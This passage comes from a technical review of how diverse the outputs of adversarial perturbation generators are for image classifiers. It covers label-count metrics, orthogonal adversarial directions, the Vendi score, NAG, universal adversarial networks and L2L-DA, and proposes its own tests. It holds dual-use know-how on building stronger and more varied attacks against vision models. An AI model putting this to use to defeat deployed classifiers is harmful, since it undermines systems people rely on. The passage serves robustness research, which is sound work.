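The count can be misleading because it includes images that the perturbation doesn't fool, which keep their original, already varied labels. If the classifier spread 50,000 clean images evenly over 1,000 classes, each label would hold 0.1% of the predictions, and a perturbation of zero would score 950.

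An attack that does something can benefit in the same way. Suppose the images that keep their labels are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes:

- A weak attack fools 60% of images and gives them all the same wrong label. The other 40% put 0.04% on each label, so the top label holds 60.04% and the count needs another 874 labels to reach 95%. The score is 875.
- A strong attack fools 90% of images and spreads them evenly over 100 wrong labels. Those 100 labels hold 91% of the predictions, and the remaining 4% takes 400 more at 0.01% each. The score is 500.

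The weak attack has only one wrong label, yet it scores much higher. Real images on which an attack fails are not spread so evenly, and the published scores are lower than these. But Mopuri and colleagues' generators follow the same pattern, since the one with the lower fooling rate had the higher count (348 labels at 76%, against 253 at 89%). That generator also had a larger weight on its diversity loss, so some of the difference may be real variety, but the count alone can't show how much.

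Even among fooled images, the label count depends on differences between the images as well as differences between the perturbations. One universal perturbation can send different images to many different labels, so a fully collapsed generator can still get a high count. Conversely, two quite different perturbations may favour the same labels because of the classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues linked each true label to the wrong label that most of its images received, and the links formed separate groups that each led mostly to one dominant label. They suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space.

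It would be better to count, for each image, the different wrong labels the classifier assigns to its perturbed versions, which would give a collapsed generator a score of 1.

### Counting independent directions

Another approach counts how many mutually orthogonal perturbations each make the classifier err on the same image. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, treat the loss as linear near the image, with gradient g. They suppose that an error requires the loss to rise by γ and that the attacker has an ℓ2 limit of ε. The best perturbation, straight along the gradient, raises the loss by ε‖g‖. Each perturbation in the set therefore has to achieve a share of that rise equal to

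α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

(Their text prints this ratio upside down, but their lemma requires it this way round.) The lemma gives the largest possible number of orthogonal perturbations that each reach this share, in an image with d entries:

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

The upper limit on k follows from the Pythagorean theorem. The squared components of g along k orthogonal directions can't add up to more than ‖g‖², and each must be at least α²‖g‖², so kα² can't exceed 1. If the best attack raises the loss by 10 and an error requires an increase of 2, then α is 0.2 and k can be as high as 25. Doubling ε halves α and raises the limit to 100. The number of directions therefore depends heavily on how far ε exceeds the smallest norm that causes an error.

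On MNIST with an ℓ2 limit of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions per image for a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. For a convolutional network the average was 15.18. These counts are lower bounds that depend on the search method. On fully connected networks, a method that stayed within the region where the network is exactly linear found an average of only 2.58 directions, and one based on second derivatives found 1.00.

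These directions are not 44 separate weaknesses. In a four-pixel image, for example, a classifier's loss might rise equally with each pixel, so that g points along (1, 1, 1, 1). The best attack then brightens all four pixels by ε/2. Brightening any single pixel by ε has half the effect, and if that is enough to fool the classifier, there are four orthogonal adversarial perturbations. They share no pixel, yet all of them exploit the classifier's sensitivity to total brightness. The lemma's construction works the same way in any number of dimensions, because every direction has a component along the same gradient. Tramèr and colleagues also drew random perturbations from the span of their directions, and these fooled the fully connected network in 99% of cases and the convolutional one in 80%. These results fit a single connected region of adversarial examples better than dozens of separate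 pockets.

An appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) constructs k orthogonal perturbations within the ℓ∞ ball, each with 1/√k of the maximum alignment with the signs of the gradient. If the loss is linear and equally sensitive to every input entry, then with k = 16 each perturbation has a quarter of the effect of the best attack.

Random directions also offer a baseline. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) shows that a random k-dimensional subspace of d dimensions very probably contains a direction whose cosine similarity with the gradient is close to √(k/d). For 100 dimensions out of 3,072, this is 0.18, so an attacker who needs less than 18% of the best possible effect can find an attack in a random subspace of that size. No one appears to have counted the independent directions among a trained generator's outputs, and anyone who did would have to compare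 the count with this baseline at the same ε.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapt a measure that ecologists use to count species. The user first chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items, and fills an n × n matrix K with the similarities between all pairs. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which are never negative and always add up to 1, the score is

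VS = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

One measure of diversity is the exponential of an entropy, which gives the effective number of distinct items. It equals 1 when all n items are identical and n when no two are at all similar.

For example, take four perturbations, A, A, B and B, where A and B are orthogonal, and let cosine similarity be the similarity function. K then consists of two 2 × 2 blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. Each block of K/4 has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, so the eigenvalues of K/4 are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, and the score is 2.

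Average pairwise distance is harder to interpret because, as Friedman and Dieng show, it becomes less sensitive as variety grows. For a large set divided equally among m orthogonal patterns, the average cosine distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from 10 patterns to 20 therefore doubles the Vendi score but raises the average distance only from 0.90 to 0.95.

The score also depends on how often each pattern occurs. A generator that outputs A for 90% of its codes and B for 10% scores 1.38. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds an adjustable order q to the formula, and lower orders give more weight to rare items. The same generator scores 1.90 at q = 0.1 and 1.11 at infinite order, which is the most sensitive to duplicates. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. A low order also makes sense for attacks, because someone mapping weaknesses wants to know about the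 rare ones.

None of this protects against noise if the similarity function compares pixels. The table gives the scores of four sets of ten corner perturbations for a 32 × 32 colour image at ε = 8/255, again using cosine similarity.

| Set of ten perturbations | Mean ℓ2 distance | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score | Attacks in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one attack | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
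| One attack on a fifth of the entries, random signs elsewhere | 2.20 | 0.80 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Five copies each of two orthogonal attacks | 1.37 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Ten random corners that fool nothing | 2.46 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0 |

All three measures rate one noisy attack as more diverse than two real ones, and useless noise as more diverse than either. Friedman and Dieng advise using their score alongside a measure of quality. For perturbations, this could mean keeping only those that fool the classifier, which would remove the useless noise in the last row but not the noisy attack in the second.

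With cosine similarity, a perturbation and its exact opposite also get a Vendi score of 1, the same as two identical perturbations, even though they are as far apart as the ball allows. This happens because their similarity matrix K has only the entries 1 and −1. A similarity function without negative values avoids the problem.

The choice of features matters just as much. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) computes the Vendi score for generated images with features that respond to a picture's content and composition and ignore changes such as brightness. These features suit images but would probably work badly for perturbations, since two attacked versions of a photograph have the same content by design. The target classifier's features would be more relevant, but they have the drawbacks described above. The Vendi score appears not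 to have been used on generated perturbations.

### An index for searches

Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, devised their diversity index to study how widely a single attack searches. They take the last ten points that the attack has visited and link every two that lie within an ℓ2 distance θ of each other. The clustering coefficient C(θ) of the resulting graph is the share of connected triples that close into triangles. With M as the largest distance in the norm ball, the index is

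DI = (1/M) ∫₀ᴹ (1 − C(θ)) dθ

Points in tight clusters form triangles at small θ, which gives a low index. Three points on a line, each 1 away from the next, form an open triple when θ is between 1 and 2, and a triangle when θ is 2 or more. With M = 4, the interval where the triple is open contributes 0.25 to the index.

When θ is too small for any links, there are no triples and C is 0/0, so anyone applying the index to a generator would first have to choose a value for C, and the result depends on that choice. Yamamura and colleagues remark that C is 1 for a graph made of separate complete pieces. If a single point counts as such a piece, ten random corners have an index close to 0, because their distances are so similar that all the links appear almost at once. Ten identical perturbations also have an index of 0. If C is instead set to 0 when there are no triples, the random corners have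 an index of about 2.46/3.48, or 0.7.

Yamamura and colleagues used the index to compare their attack, which follows conjugate gradient directions, with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Their attack had a higher index and, with five restarts, a higher success rate on 63 of 64 classifiers, though mostly by less than one percentage point. On the classifier with the largest gain, the success rate rose from 49.67% to 55.77%. Using the conjugate directions only at the first and largest step size gave the same 55.77%, while using them only at later step sizes gave 50.85%, so the wider early search seems to have produced most of the gain.

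This is unusually good evidence that a kind of diversity matters, but it concerns diversity along the path to one perturbation. Ten points on a path needn't be adversarial examples, and a wide search can end at the same one every time. Comparing target classes comes closer to comparing the attacks themselves. On CIFAR-10, the conjugate gradient attack's target class differed from Auto-PGD's in 96.14% of the cases where only the conjugate gradient attack succeeded, and in 6.18% of the cases where both did.

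### Testing what the perturbations do

A functional test changes the perturbation or the classifier and checks whether the attack still works. The tests below are this report's own proposals. They are based on experiments that others ran for different purposes, and they have no published results on generators.

**Removing the shared average (proposed here).** One can draw n perturbations for one image, subtract their average from each, and rescale the remainders to the norm bound. The next step is to attack the image with the original perturbations, the remainders, the rescaled average alone, and random noise of the same size. If the average works by itself and the remainders do no better than noise, the set is probably one attack plus variation that doesn't contribute to it. The noisy generator described earlier would fail this test, because averaging many draws leaves the fixed fifth, and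 subtracting that average leaves only random signs.

The four single-pixel attacks would fail too. Their average is (ε/4, ε/4, ε/4, ε/4), and subtracting it from the first attack gives (3ε/4, −ε/4, −ε/4, −ε/4). These entries sum to zero, so the attack no longer changes the total brightness, although it still has 87% of its original length.

A set can also fail this test even when its attacks exploit different faults. If it contains only two attacks, A and B, in equal numbers, the remainder of A after subtracting the mean is (A − B)/2, and the effects of A and −B may cancel. With ten different attacks in equal numbers, each remainder keeps nine tenths of its own attack. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence that a set contains more than one attack than failing is that it contains only one.

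**Comparing only the effective patches (proposed here).** Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 × 80 pixels from a universal perturbation and measured how often each patch succeeded alone. The most successful patches were also the most recognisable as the target class. One could use the same procedure to find the effective patches of two perturbations, then compare only those patches, allowing for shifts and ignoring the ineffective noise elsewhere.

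One test, proposed here, is to compare which images the two perturbations fool. If two universal perturbations each fool 80% of images, together they might fool anywhere from 80% to 100%, or 96% if their successes are independent. But some images are easier for any attack to fool, so even unrelated perturbations will probably overlap more than independence would predict. The overlap between attacks from separately built methods would be a fairer baseline.

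The same comparison works across models if one records which classifiers each perturbation fools. *DVERGE* (2020), a method for training groups of classifiers, similarly defines the diversity between two classifiers by a quantity that corresponds to how well attacks transfer between them. Comparing these records can separate perturbations that look equivalent on the surrogate, as Tramèr and colleagues' directions show. On average, 24.87 of the 44.28 directions that fooled one fully connected network also fooled a second, but for convolutional networks only 2.24 of 15.18 did. A second classifier has a different gradient, and orthogonal perturbations can align with it to very different degrees. Perturbations that reveal no new faults in one classifier might therefore still help an attacker who can't see the target.

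**Defending against one and attacking with the others (proposed here).** Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a classifier for five more epochs on images that each had an even chance of receiving a perturbation from a pool of ten universal ones. They then computed a new universal perturbation against the retrained classifier, and it fooled the classifier on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before retraining. The pool may have missed some of the classifier's existing faults, or the retraining may have created new ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because they computed the new perturbation after retraining.

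One can compare two perturbations, A and B, by retraining a copy of the classifier against A alone and then attacking it with B, unchanged. A second copy should get the same amount of further training on clean images as a control, because any retraining shifts the weights and may weaken a perturbation fitted to the old ones. Suppose both perturbations fool 90% of images at first and 85% after the clean training, and retraining against A reduces A's rate to 20%. If B's rate falls to 25%, the defence works against both. If it stays at 80%, B very likely relies on something that the defence left in place.

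The comparison should run in both directions, since a defence against the broader of two attacks may stop the narrower one even if a defence against the narrower one doesn't stop the broader. If each defence makes the other attack less successful, the perturbations may still be different, because training against one strong perturbation might make the classifier more robust in general. Retraining against random noise of the same size would show how much of the drop in success comes from exposure to perturbed images of any kind.

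## Can one generator learn many perturbations that each work on most images?

Mopuri and colleagues built NAG to learn a distribution of universal perturbations for one classifier. Its perturbations work on most images, with average fooling rates between 78% and 96% on seven ImageNet classifiers. The evidence that they are different attacks is weaker, because it is mainly a count of predicted labels, which NAG's training rewards almost directly and which also rises when an attack fails.

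### One training step

A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of codes, each made of ten random numbers between −1 and 1, and an equal number of training images. The batch size is 32 or 64, depending on the classifier.
2. Run the codes through the generator, whose scaled tanh keeps every entry of a perturbation between −10 and 10 on pixel values from 0 to 255.
3. Add one perturbation to each image.
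4. Shuffle the perturbations so that none stays with its image, and add them to the same clean images again. Every image now has two attacked versions with two different perturbations.
5. Run the clean images and both attacked batches through the classifier, compute the loss, and update the generator's weights. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

The loss has two parts. Let c be the label that the classifier predicts for the clean image, and q′c the probability it still gives to c after the attack. The fooling loss is

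L_f = −log(1 − q′c)

It equals 2.30 when q′c is 0.9 and 0.11 when q′c is 0.1. True labels aren't needed, because c is the classifier's prediction.

This loss has its largest gradients on images that the attack has not yet fooled. Its slope with respect to the classifier's raw score for c is exactly q′c, which is close to 1 when the classifier still confidently predicts c and close to 0 when it assigns c almost no probability. The usual alternative, minimising log q′c, has a slope of 1 − q′c, so its gradients are largest on images that are already fooled. With NAG's loss, the fooling gradient is small once a perturbation succeeds, so the diversity loss can change the perturbation more freely.

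The diversity loss compares the classifier's outputs for the two attacked versions of each image:

L_d = −Σ d( f(xₙ + δₙ), f(xₙ + δₙ′) )

Here f gives the output probabilities, d is cosine distance, and δₙ′ is the perturbation that image n received after the shuffle. The total loss is L_f + λL_d, where λ is normally 1.

For example, a classifier with the labels cat, dog and car might give a picture of a cat the probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) under one perturbation and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) under another. Each perturbation has a fooling loss of 0.11, and the cosine distance between the outputs is 0.74, so the total loss is about −0.64. If both perturbations produced the dog output, the distance would be 0 and the total loss 0.11. The loss is therefore lower when the generator's perturbations move the same picture to different wrong labels.

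### Why the classifier replaces the discriminator

Mopuri and colleagues had no sample perturbations to train a discriminator on. They knew only that the perturbations should fool the classifier, so they used the classifier itself to check this. Because the classifier is frozen, only the generator is optimised, rather than two networks being trained against each other.

Training was very repeatable. Ten runs against VGG-F, a fairly shallow classifier, gave fooling rates between 93.32% and 93.74% on held-out images. Replacing the output probabilities in the diversity loss with activations from either of two convolutional layers changed the average fooling rate by little more than one percentage point.

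NAG's training never compares the generator's outputs with the full set of universal perturbations. Unlike a discriminator, the frozen classifier can't detect that a kind of attack is missing, and the diversity loss only encourages the outputs in a batch to differ from one another. The paper's claim that NAG "can capture the distribution of perturbations" is therefore stronger than its method can establish.

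### Fooling rates

Mopuri and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of seven classifiers, using 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten from each class. They tested the generators on the 50,000 validation images. The table compares NAG with the earlier attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which computes one universal perturbation at a time. For NAG, the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the rate over 100 perturbations.

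| Classifier | NAG, mean fooling rate | Standard deviation | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.10% | 1.84 | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 96.44% | 1.56 | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.37% | 1.55 | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 77.57% | 2.77 | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 83.78% | 2.45 | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.64% | 2.73 | not reported |
| ResNet-152 | 87.24% | 2.72 | 84.0% |

On the six classifiers with figures for both attacks, NAG averages 88.3% and the earlier attack 84.3%. GoogLeNet alone accounts for about half of that difference. The paper reports a larger headline improvement of 8 points because it also counts attacks on classifiers that the generator did not train against.

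The standard deviations reveal more about the generator than the averages do. They are small, so almost any code gives a strong attack. For instance, a perturbation two standard deviations below the mean would still fool GoogLeNet on 87% of images. The standard deviations are also not zero, so the generator doesn't always produce the same perturbation, which would have the same fooling rate each time on the same 50,000 images. But the variation could still come from noise added to a single attack.

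### The label count

For VGG-F, Mopuri and colleagues found that 257 labels covered 95% of the predictions on images perturbed by NAG, compared with 173 for the earlier attack. They credit the 48.6% increase to the diversity loss. The two attacks fooled VGG-F at nearly the same rate, so the images on which they failed can't explain much of the increase.

This comparison may be uneven. The 257 comes from a histogram averaged over ten of NAG's perturbations, but the paper doesn't state how many perturbations were used to get the 173. If it was only one, averaging over ten separately computed universal perturbations might have raised the earlier attack's count too.

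The count is also close to what NAG's training already rewards. When the classifier is confident, its output is nearly 1 for one label and 0 for the rest, so the cosine distance between two outputs is about 1 if the labels differ and about 0 if they match. Maximising this distance therefore pushes the generator towards pairs of perturbations that make the classifier label the same image differently. The count pools predictions over all images, whereas the loss compares two versions of one image, but a generator that does well on the loss will usually spread its predictions over more labels overall. A high count is therefore good evidence that training worked as intended, but much weaker evidence that the perturbations exploit different faults.

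One of the paper's illustrations comes closer to a useful test. It shows one image with four perturbations from the same generator, and GoogLeNet gives each of the four versions a different wrong label. Mopuri and colleagues could have counted the different wrong labels in this way for every image in the validation set.

### Trading success for variety

The clearest test of the diversity loss varies its weight, λ. Mopuri and colleagues trained three generators against ResNet-50, with weights of 10, 1 and 0.1. A larger weight gave more predicted labels but a lower fooling rate, and they conclude that adjusting λ can trade attack strength for variety.

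Some of the additional labels must come from unfooled images, which keep their original predictions. The validation set has 50 images in each of its 1,000 classes, so the unfooled images under any one label make up at most about 0.1% of all predictions. At a weight of 10, fooled images account for 76.26% of predictions. Reaching 95% therefore requires at least another 18.74% from unfooled images, which takes at least 187 labels. Any attack with that fooling rate would need at least this many labels, even if it gave every fooled image the same wrong label.

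The last column of the table shows hypothetical generators that do not differ in variety. For each one, fooled images spread evenly over the same 43 labels, and unfooled images spread evenly over 387 others. The numbers 43 and 387 are also hypothetical, chosen to match the first and last published counts.

| Diversity weight | Fooling rate | Published count | Minimum due to unfooled images | Count with the same 43 wrong labels |
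|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 | about 187 | 348 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 | about 84 | 285 |
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 | about 60 | 253 |

Failed attacks could therefore account for the whole rise from 253 to 348, but the middle row suggests that they explain only part of it. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added 62 labels while the fooling rate fell by only 2.4 points. The imaginary generators gain just 32 labels over the same step, so the most likely explanation is some real increase in the variety of wrong labels. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 added 33 labels, and the fooling rate fell by 10.4 points. The imaginary generators gain 63 labels over that step, so the published increase is smaller than failed attacks alone might produce.

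At a large weight λ, the loss can even reward failure. In the cat example, suppose half of the codes lead to dog and half to car, with the probabilities given above. If a third of the codes instead fail, leaving the output at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the rest are split equally between dog and car, two random draws disagree two thirds of the time instead of half, but the average fooling loss rises from 0.11 to 0.61. If training averages both losses over the batch, the total rises from −0.27 to 0.11 at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it falls from −3.60 to −4.34, so the generator gets a lower loss when a third of its attacks fail. The incentive is weaker on ImageNet, which has many more wrong labels, but it still exists. Comparing only pairs of successful attacks, as suggested earlier for the diversity measure, would remove it from the loss too.

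The experiment also didn't include a generator trained with zero weight on the diversity loss, so we can't tell how many of the 253 labels at the lowest weight are due to that loss.

### Moving between codes

Mopuri and colleagues also chose two random codes for a generator, took ten points on the straight line between them, and measured the fooling rate of the perturbation generated from each point. For both ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, the patterns changed gradually and the fooling rates stayed high throughout. In the GoogLeNet sequence, circular shapes gave way to curtain-like folds and then to waves.

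The gradual change is expected because the generator is a continuous function. The steady fooling rates are more interesting, because they show that a path of perturbations that all work can connect visibly different patterns. A generator can vary its output along such a path with little loss in fooling rate, which removes one of the pressures towards collapse. However, training draws codes from the whole cube between −1 and 1, including the points between any two codes, so it had already pushed the generator to succeed there. The result describes only the surface that NAG learned and doesn't show whether other universal perturbations lie off it.

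It also leaves open whether the circles and the waves exploit the same weakness. The connected path could reflect a single broad weakness that many patterns can trigger, or a gradual shift from one weakness to another. Applying the retraining test described earlier to the two ends of the path would help to separate these explanations.

### How much data, and how many classifiers

NAG needs a fair amount of data. Against ResNet-152, its fooling rate was 61.54% with 1,000 training images, 78.18% with 4,000, 87.24% with 10,000 and 91.16% with 50,000. Hayes and Danezis found a similar dependence for their generator on CIFAR-10. It fooled the classifier on 17.1% of the test images when trained on 50 images, and on 80.2% when trained on a fifth of the dataset.

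Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, report almost the opposite. They attacked ResNet-50 with a generator and with a directly optimised perturbation, and the amount of training data hardly affected either attack, even with only 100 images. Their generator takes the image as input instead of a random code, and they used a different loss and classifier, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters. Learning many universal perturbations may take more data than learning one, but neither experiment tests this.

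A single generator can also attack several classifiers at once. Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator on the summed losses of all seven classifiers. Its perturbations fooled between 73.73% and 86.94% of images, depending on the classifier, and 80.07% on average. The seven dedicated generators average 88.0% against their own classifiers, so sharing one generator lowers the average fooling rate by about 8 points.

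The paper instead compares the joint generator with the one trained on VGG-19 alone, which averages 72.62% over all seven. That comparison favours the joint generator, which trained against every classifier in the test. Even so, 80% is notable, because it means a ten-number code can select among many perturbations that each fool seven quite different networks on most images.

### A generator without a diversity loss

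Hayes and Danezis developed their universal adversarial network, which has no diversity loss, at about the same time as NAG. On ImageNet, with the same limit of 10, it caused errors on 84.6% of images for VGG-19 and 88.1% for ResNet-152. NAG's fooling rates were 83.78% and 87.24%. Error rate and fooling rate are slightly different measures, but the two generators are similar in strength.

So strong universal attacks don't need a diversity loss, and adding one with a weight of 1 doesn't seem to weaken them much. It's harder to tell whether the loss makes the attacks more varied, because Hayes and Danezis compared the patterns, Mopuri and colleagues counted labels, and neither used the other's measure.

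An experiment by Hayes and Danezis bears on how much of a classifier's weakness one generator finds. They trained a generator against a CIFAR-10 classifier, retrained the classifier on the generator's perturbations, then trained a new generator against the retrained classifier, and repeated this for 20 rounds. After each retraining, the classifier labelled nearly all of the attacked images correctly. Each new generator then fooled it again, and the attacks' success levelled off after falling by only about 25% from the first round.

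As in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' retraining experiment, the new attacks may exploit weaknesses that the earlier generator missed or ones that the retraining created. Running the same game with NAG would test the diversity loss far better than counting labels does, because the next generator should succeed less often if the earlier one covered more of the weaknesses.

### Mixing stored perturbations

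There is a much cheaper way to produce large numbers of universal perturbations. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, needed many of them to train a defence, and turned 25 stored perturbations into 2,000 by mixing. Their procedure starts from v = 0 and repeats

v ← αv_new + (1 − α)v

where v_new is a random stored perturbation and α a random number between 0 and 1. It stops when the ℓ2 length of v exceeds that of the shortest stored perturbation. Since each step takes a weighted average, no pixel can change by more than the largest change in the stored set, and the mixture needs no projection to stay within the ℓ∞ bound.

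The stopping rule, however, allows very few real mixtures. An equal mixture of two orthogonal perturbations is only 71% as long as either one, and Borkar and colleagues kept the cosine similarity between their test perturbations below 0.15. If the stored perturbations are as close to orthogonal as those test perturbations, and the longest is 10% longer than the shortest, a mixture can pass the threshold only when one stored perturbation supplies at least about 80% of its weight, so most of the 2,000 would be slightly altered copies of the original 25.

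Near-copies may still have helped, just as small changes to training images often reduce overfitting. Borkar and colleagues report neither fooling rates for the mixtures nor a comparison with a defence trained on the 25 originals. NAG's advantage over mixing is that it can produce patterns unlike any in a stored set, but mixing needs no training beyond the attacks that supply the set.

### What others found when they used NAG

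Hayes and Danezis tried to replicate NAG from the first version of its paper, without access to the code, and failed. They compared the published numbers instead. Mopuri and colleagues have since released their code.

Borkar and colleagues included NAG in their tests of the defence, using public code for every attack. Against undefended classifiers, NAG's perturbations were considerably weaker than the original paper suggests. The reported score is accuracy on a half-clean, half-attacked set divided by accuracy on clean images. NAG's score on CaffeNet was 0.670, so the classifier kept 34% of its clean accuracy on the attacked half and classified about 19% of those images correctly. The attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left only about 11% correct.

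The 19% figure is hard to reconcile with the 96.44% fooling rate that Mopuri and colleagues report for CaffeNet. At that rate, fewer than 4% of images keep the label the classifier first gave them. The remaining 15% would have to be images that the classifier got wrong until the perturbation corrected them, which would be unusual for an attack. A different copy of CaffeNet, different settings or an unusually weak sample from the generator might explain the gap, but Borkar and colleagues don't discuss it.

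Their defence results are more favourable to NAG. The defence repairs a classifier's internal features and was trained only on perturbations from the earlier attack. If it doesn't change accuracy on clean images, the defended CaffeNet kept about 95% of its clean accuracy under that attack but only 68% under NAG. It kept 88% under a third attack, which had done about as much damage as NAG before the defence. NAG's perturbations thus seem to rely partly on something that the earlier attack's don't, even though NAG's did less damage to the undefended network. This difference between the two methods doesn't establish that NAG's own perturbations differ from each other in the same way.

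Weng and colleagues describe NAG's losses in their comparative evaluation but don't test NAG. They compare six other losses, none of which rewards diversity. With the same limit of 10 as NAG and twice as many training images, single perturbations optimised directly with a cosine loss fooled 94.75% of images on ResNet-50, 97.31% on VGG-16 and 96.27% on VGG-19. All three rates are well above NAG's averages, so an attacker who needs only one universal perturbation now has better options.

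Weng and colleagues describe a later method, Ask, Acquire and Attack, which keeps NAG's loss but needs no real training images. It first synthesises images that the classifier confidently assigns to each class, then trains the generator on them.

*The Power of Many* (2025) gets its variety from the classifiers instead of from a code. It replaces the classifier under attack with a randomly initialised one at the start of every training epoch, so the generator can't adapt to any particular set of weights. After training, the generator is a fixed function of the image and serves as data augmentation for robust training.

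*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) aims to make universal perturbations work on unseen images. It reports the highest fooling rate of the methods compared on each of five classifiers. In transfer attacks built from only 500 training images, its method improved on a standard gradient-based method by 8.22% to 45.19%, depending on the surrogate model.

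## Can a generator attack the same image in many ways?

NAG's perturbations have to work on most images, so changing its latent code only produces different universal attacks. A generator that takes the image as input can use the code to vary its attack on that image. Jang and colleagues built such a generator, L2L-DA, and trained classifiers against it. L2L-DA refines each perturbation over several steps, and its training includes a diversity loss. On MNIST, their classifier appeared to be about five points more robust than a PGD-trained one, but this lead disappeared in an independent test.

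Bose and colleagues had a similar aim in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modelling*, but the distribution of attacks they model could still put all its probability on a single perturbation. L2L-DA's diversity loss is meant to prevent that.

### Ten steps and eight random numbers

Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, describe L2L-DA's generator as taking in three things: the image, the gradient of the classifier's loss, and random noise. In outline, each of its recursive steps is

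δᵗ⁺¹ = Π( δᵗ + s · g(x + δᵗ, ∇L, z) )

where s is the step size and ∇L the gradient. This is PGD's update with a trained network in place of the sign of the gradient. If the network simply returned that sign and ignored z, the attack would be ordinary PGD. The design can therefore match PGD in principle, and training can teach it to do something else.

In the implementation that Jang and colleagues released, the generator takes ten steps and its code has eight numbers. The step size is 0.25 on both MNIST, where ε is 0.3, and CIFAR-10, where ε is 8/255. This is presumably a fraction of ε, since an absolute step of 0.25 would be about eight times the CIFAR-10 limit. If each output entry stays between −1 and 1, ten steps can move a pixel by up to 2.5ε. That is more than the 2ε needed to cross the ball from −ε to ε, so the generator can reverse an early choice.

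With one code for the whole run, a small change to the code can move the perturbation in at most eight independent directions. Drawing a new code at every step would raise the limit to 80.

L2L-DA is a white-box attack because it needs the classifier's gradient whenever it attacks, whereas Baluja and Fischer's networks need no access to the classifier after training. Much of L2L-DA's strength may also come from the gradient rather than from what its network has learned.

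### Deterministic attackers

The method most similar to L2L-DA is the learned attacker in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), which is trained together with a classifier. According to Baytaş and Deb, one version takes only the image as input, another also takes the gradient, and a multi-step version uses a recurrent network to imitate PGD. None of these takes a random code, so with a fixed classifier, each version always produces the same perturbation for the same image.

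Baytaş and Deb write that L2L-DA gives more robust classifiers than this learned attacker, but the CIFAR-10 figures they collect from the original papers show the opposite. Under PGD with 100 steps, robust accuracy is 52.12% for the learned attacker and 38.39% for L2L-DA. These figures can't show whether adding randomness helped or hurt, because the two methods used different networks, and L2L-DA's was a small one, ResNet-20.

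### Training the generator and classifier in turn

The generator and classifier have opposing goals. For each image, the generator produces perturbations from two codes, z₁ and z₂, and its weights move so as to raise

L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · R(z₁, z₂)

R is the diversity loss, written here as a reward, and λ is its coefficient. Training then updates the classifier's weights to lower L on the attacked images. The diversity term does not directly affect the classifier, which benefits only if more varied attacks are better training data.

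Unlike PGD, the generator keeps its weights from one batch to the next, so it can reuse what worked on earlier images. It also trains against a changing classifier, so the best attack keeps changing. Even a fully collapsed generator would therefore produce different attacks over the course of training. Training the same generator with λ set to 0 would test whether the diversity loss adds anything beyond this variation. The commands that Jang and colleagues published all use a positive λ.

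Those commands also show that, after joint training, the user fine-tunes the generator for 48,000 steps against a trained classifier before using it to attack that classifier.

### The ratio loss

The diversity loss comes from earlier work on image generators by an overlapping group of researchers. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, wanted a network that turns, say, a sketch into several different photographs. Such networks often collapse. The remedy is to reward

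R(z₁, z₂) = min( ‖g(x, z₁) − g(x, z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖, τ )

averaged over random pairs of codes. The cap τ keeps the ratio from growing without limit. If the generator has collapsed, the ratio is 0.

The ratio is closely related to the generator's slope. As the code moves in a straight line from z₁ to z₂, the output can't travel further than the average slope along the line times the line's length. Dividing by that length gives

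‖g(x, z₁) − g(x, z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ average of ‖∂g/∂z‖ along the line

A higher ratio therefore requires a steeper slope, so the code must have more influence on the output.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a low ratio lets collapse spread. Suppose one training update moves the output for z₁ a distance η towards some popular pattern. The outputs for codes near z₁ then move towards it too, within a radius of at most η/(4q), where q is the smallest ratio between z₁ and any other code, taking the larger of its values before and after the update. With η = 0.2, the maximum radius is 0.5 if q is 0.1 and 0.05 if q is 1.

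They describe the loss as encouraging a one-to-one mapping from codes to outputs. Without the cap, it can do the opposite. Take a single code number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and two patterns a distance d apart. A generator that moves steadily from one pattern to the other has a ratio of d/2 for every pair of codes. A generator that outputs one pattern for all negative codes and the other for all positive codes has a ratio of 0 for half of the pairs, but pairs just either side of zero have enormous ratios. Its average is

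½ · d · 2 ln 2 ≈ 0.69d

So the abrupt generator, which has only two outputs, scores higher than the steady one, which has a range of them. A cap of τ = d/2 reverses the order, with the abrupt generator scoring 0.25d and the steady one 0.5d. Yang and colleagues drop the cap when the network's outputs are bounded. The commands for L2L-DA set a diversity weight but no cap.

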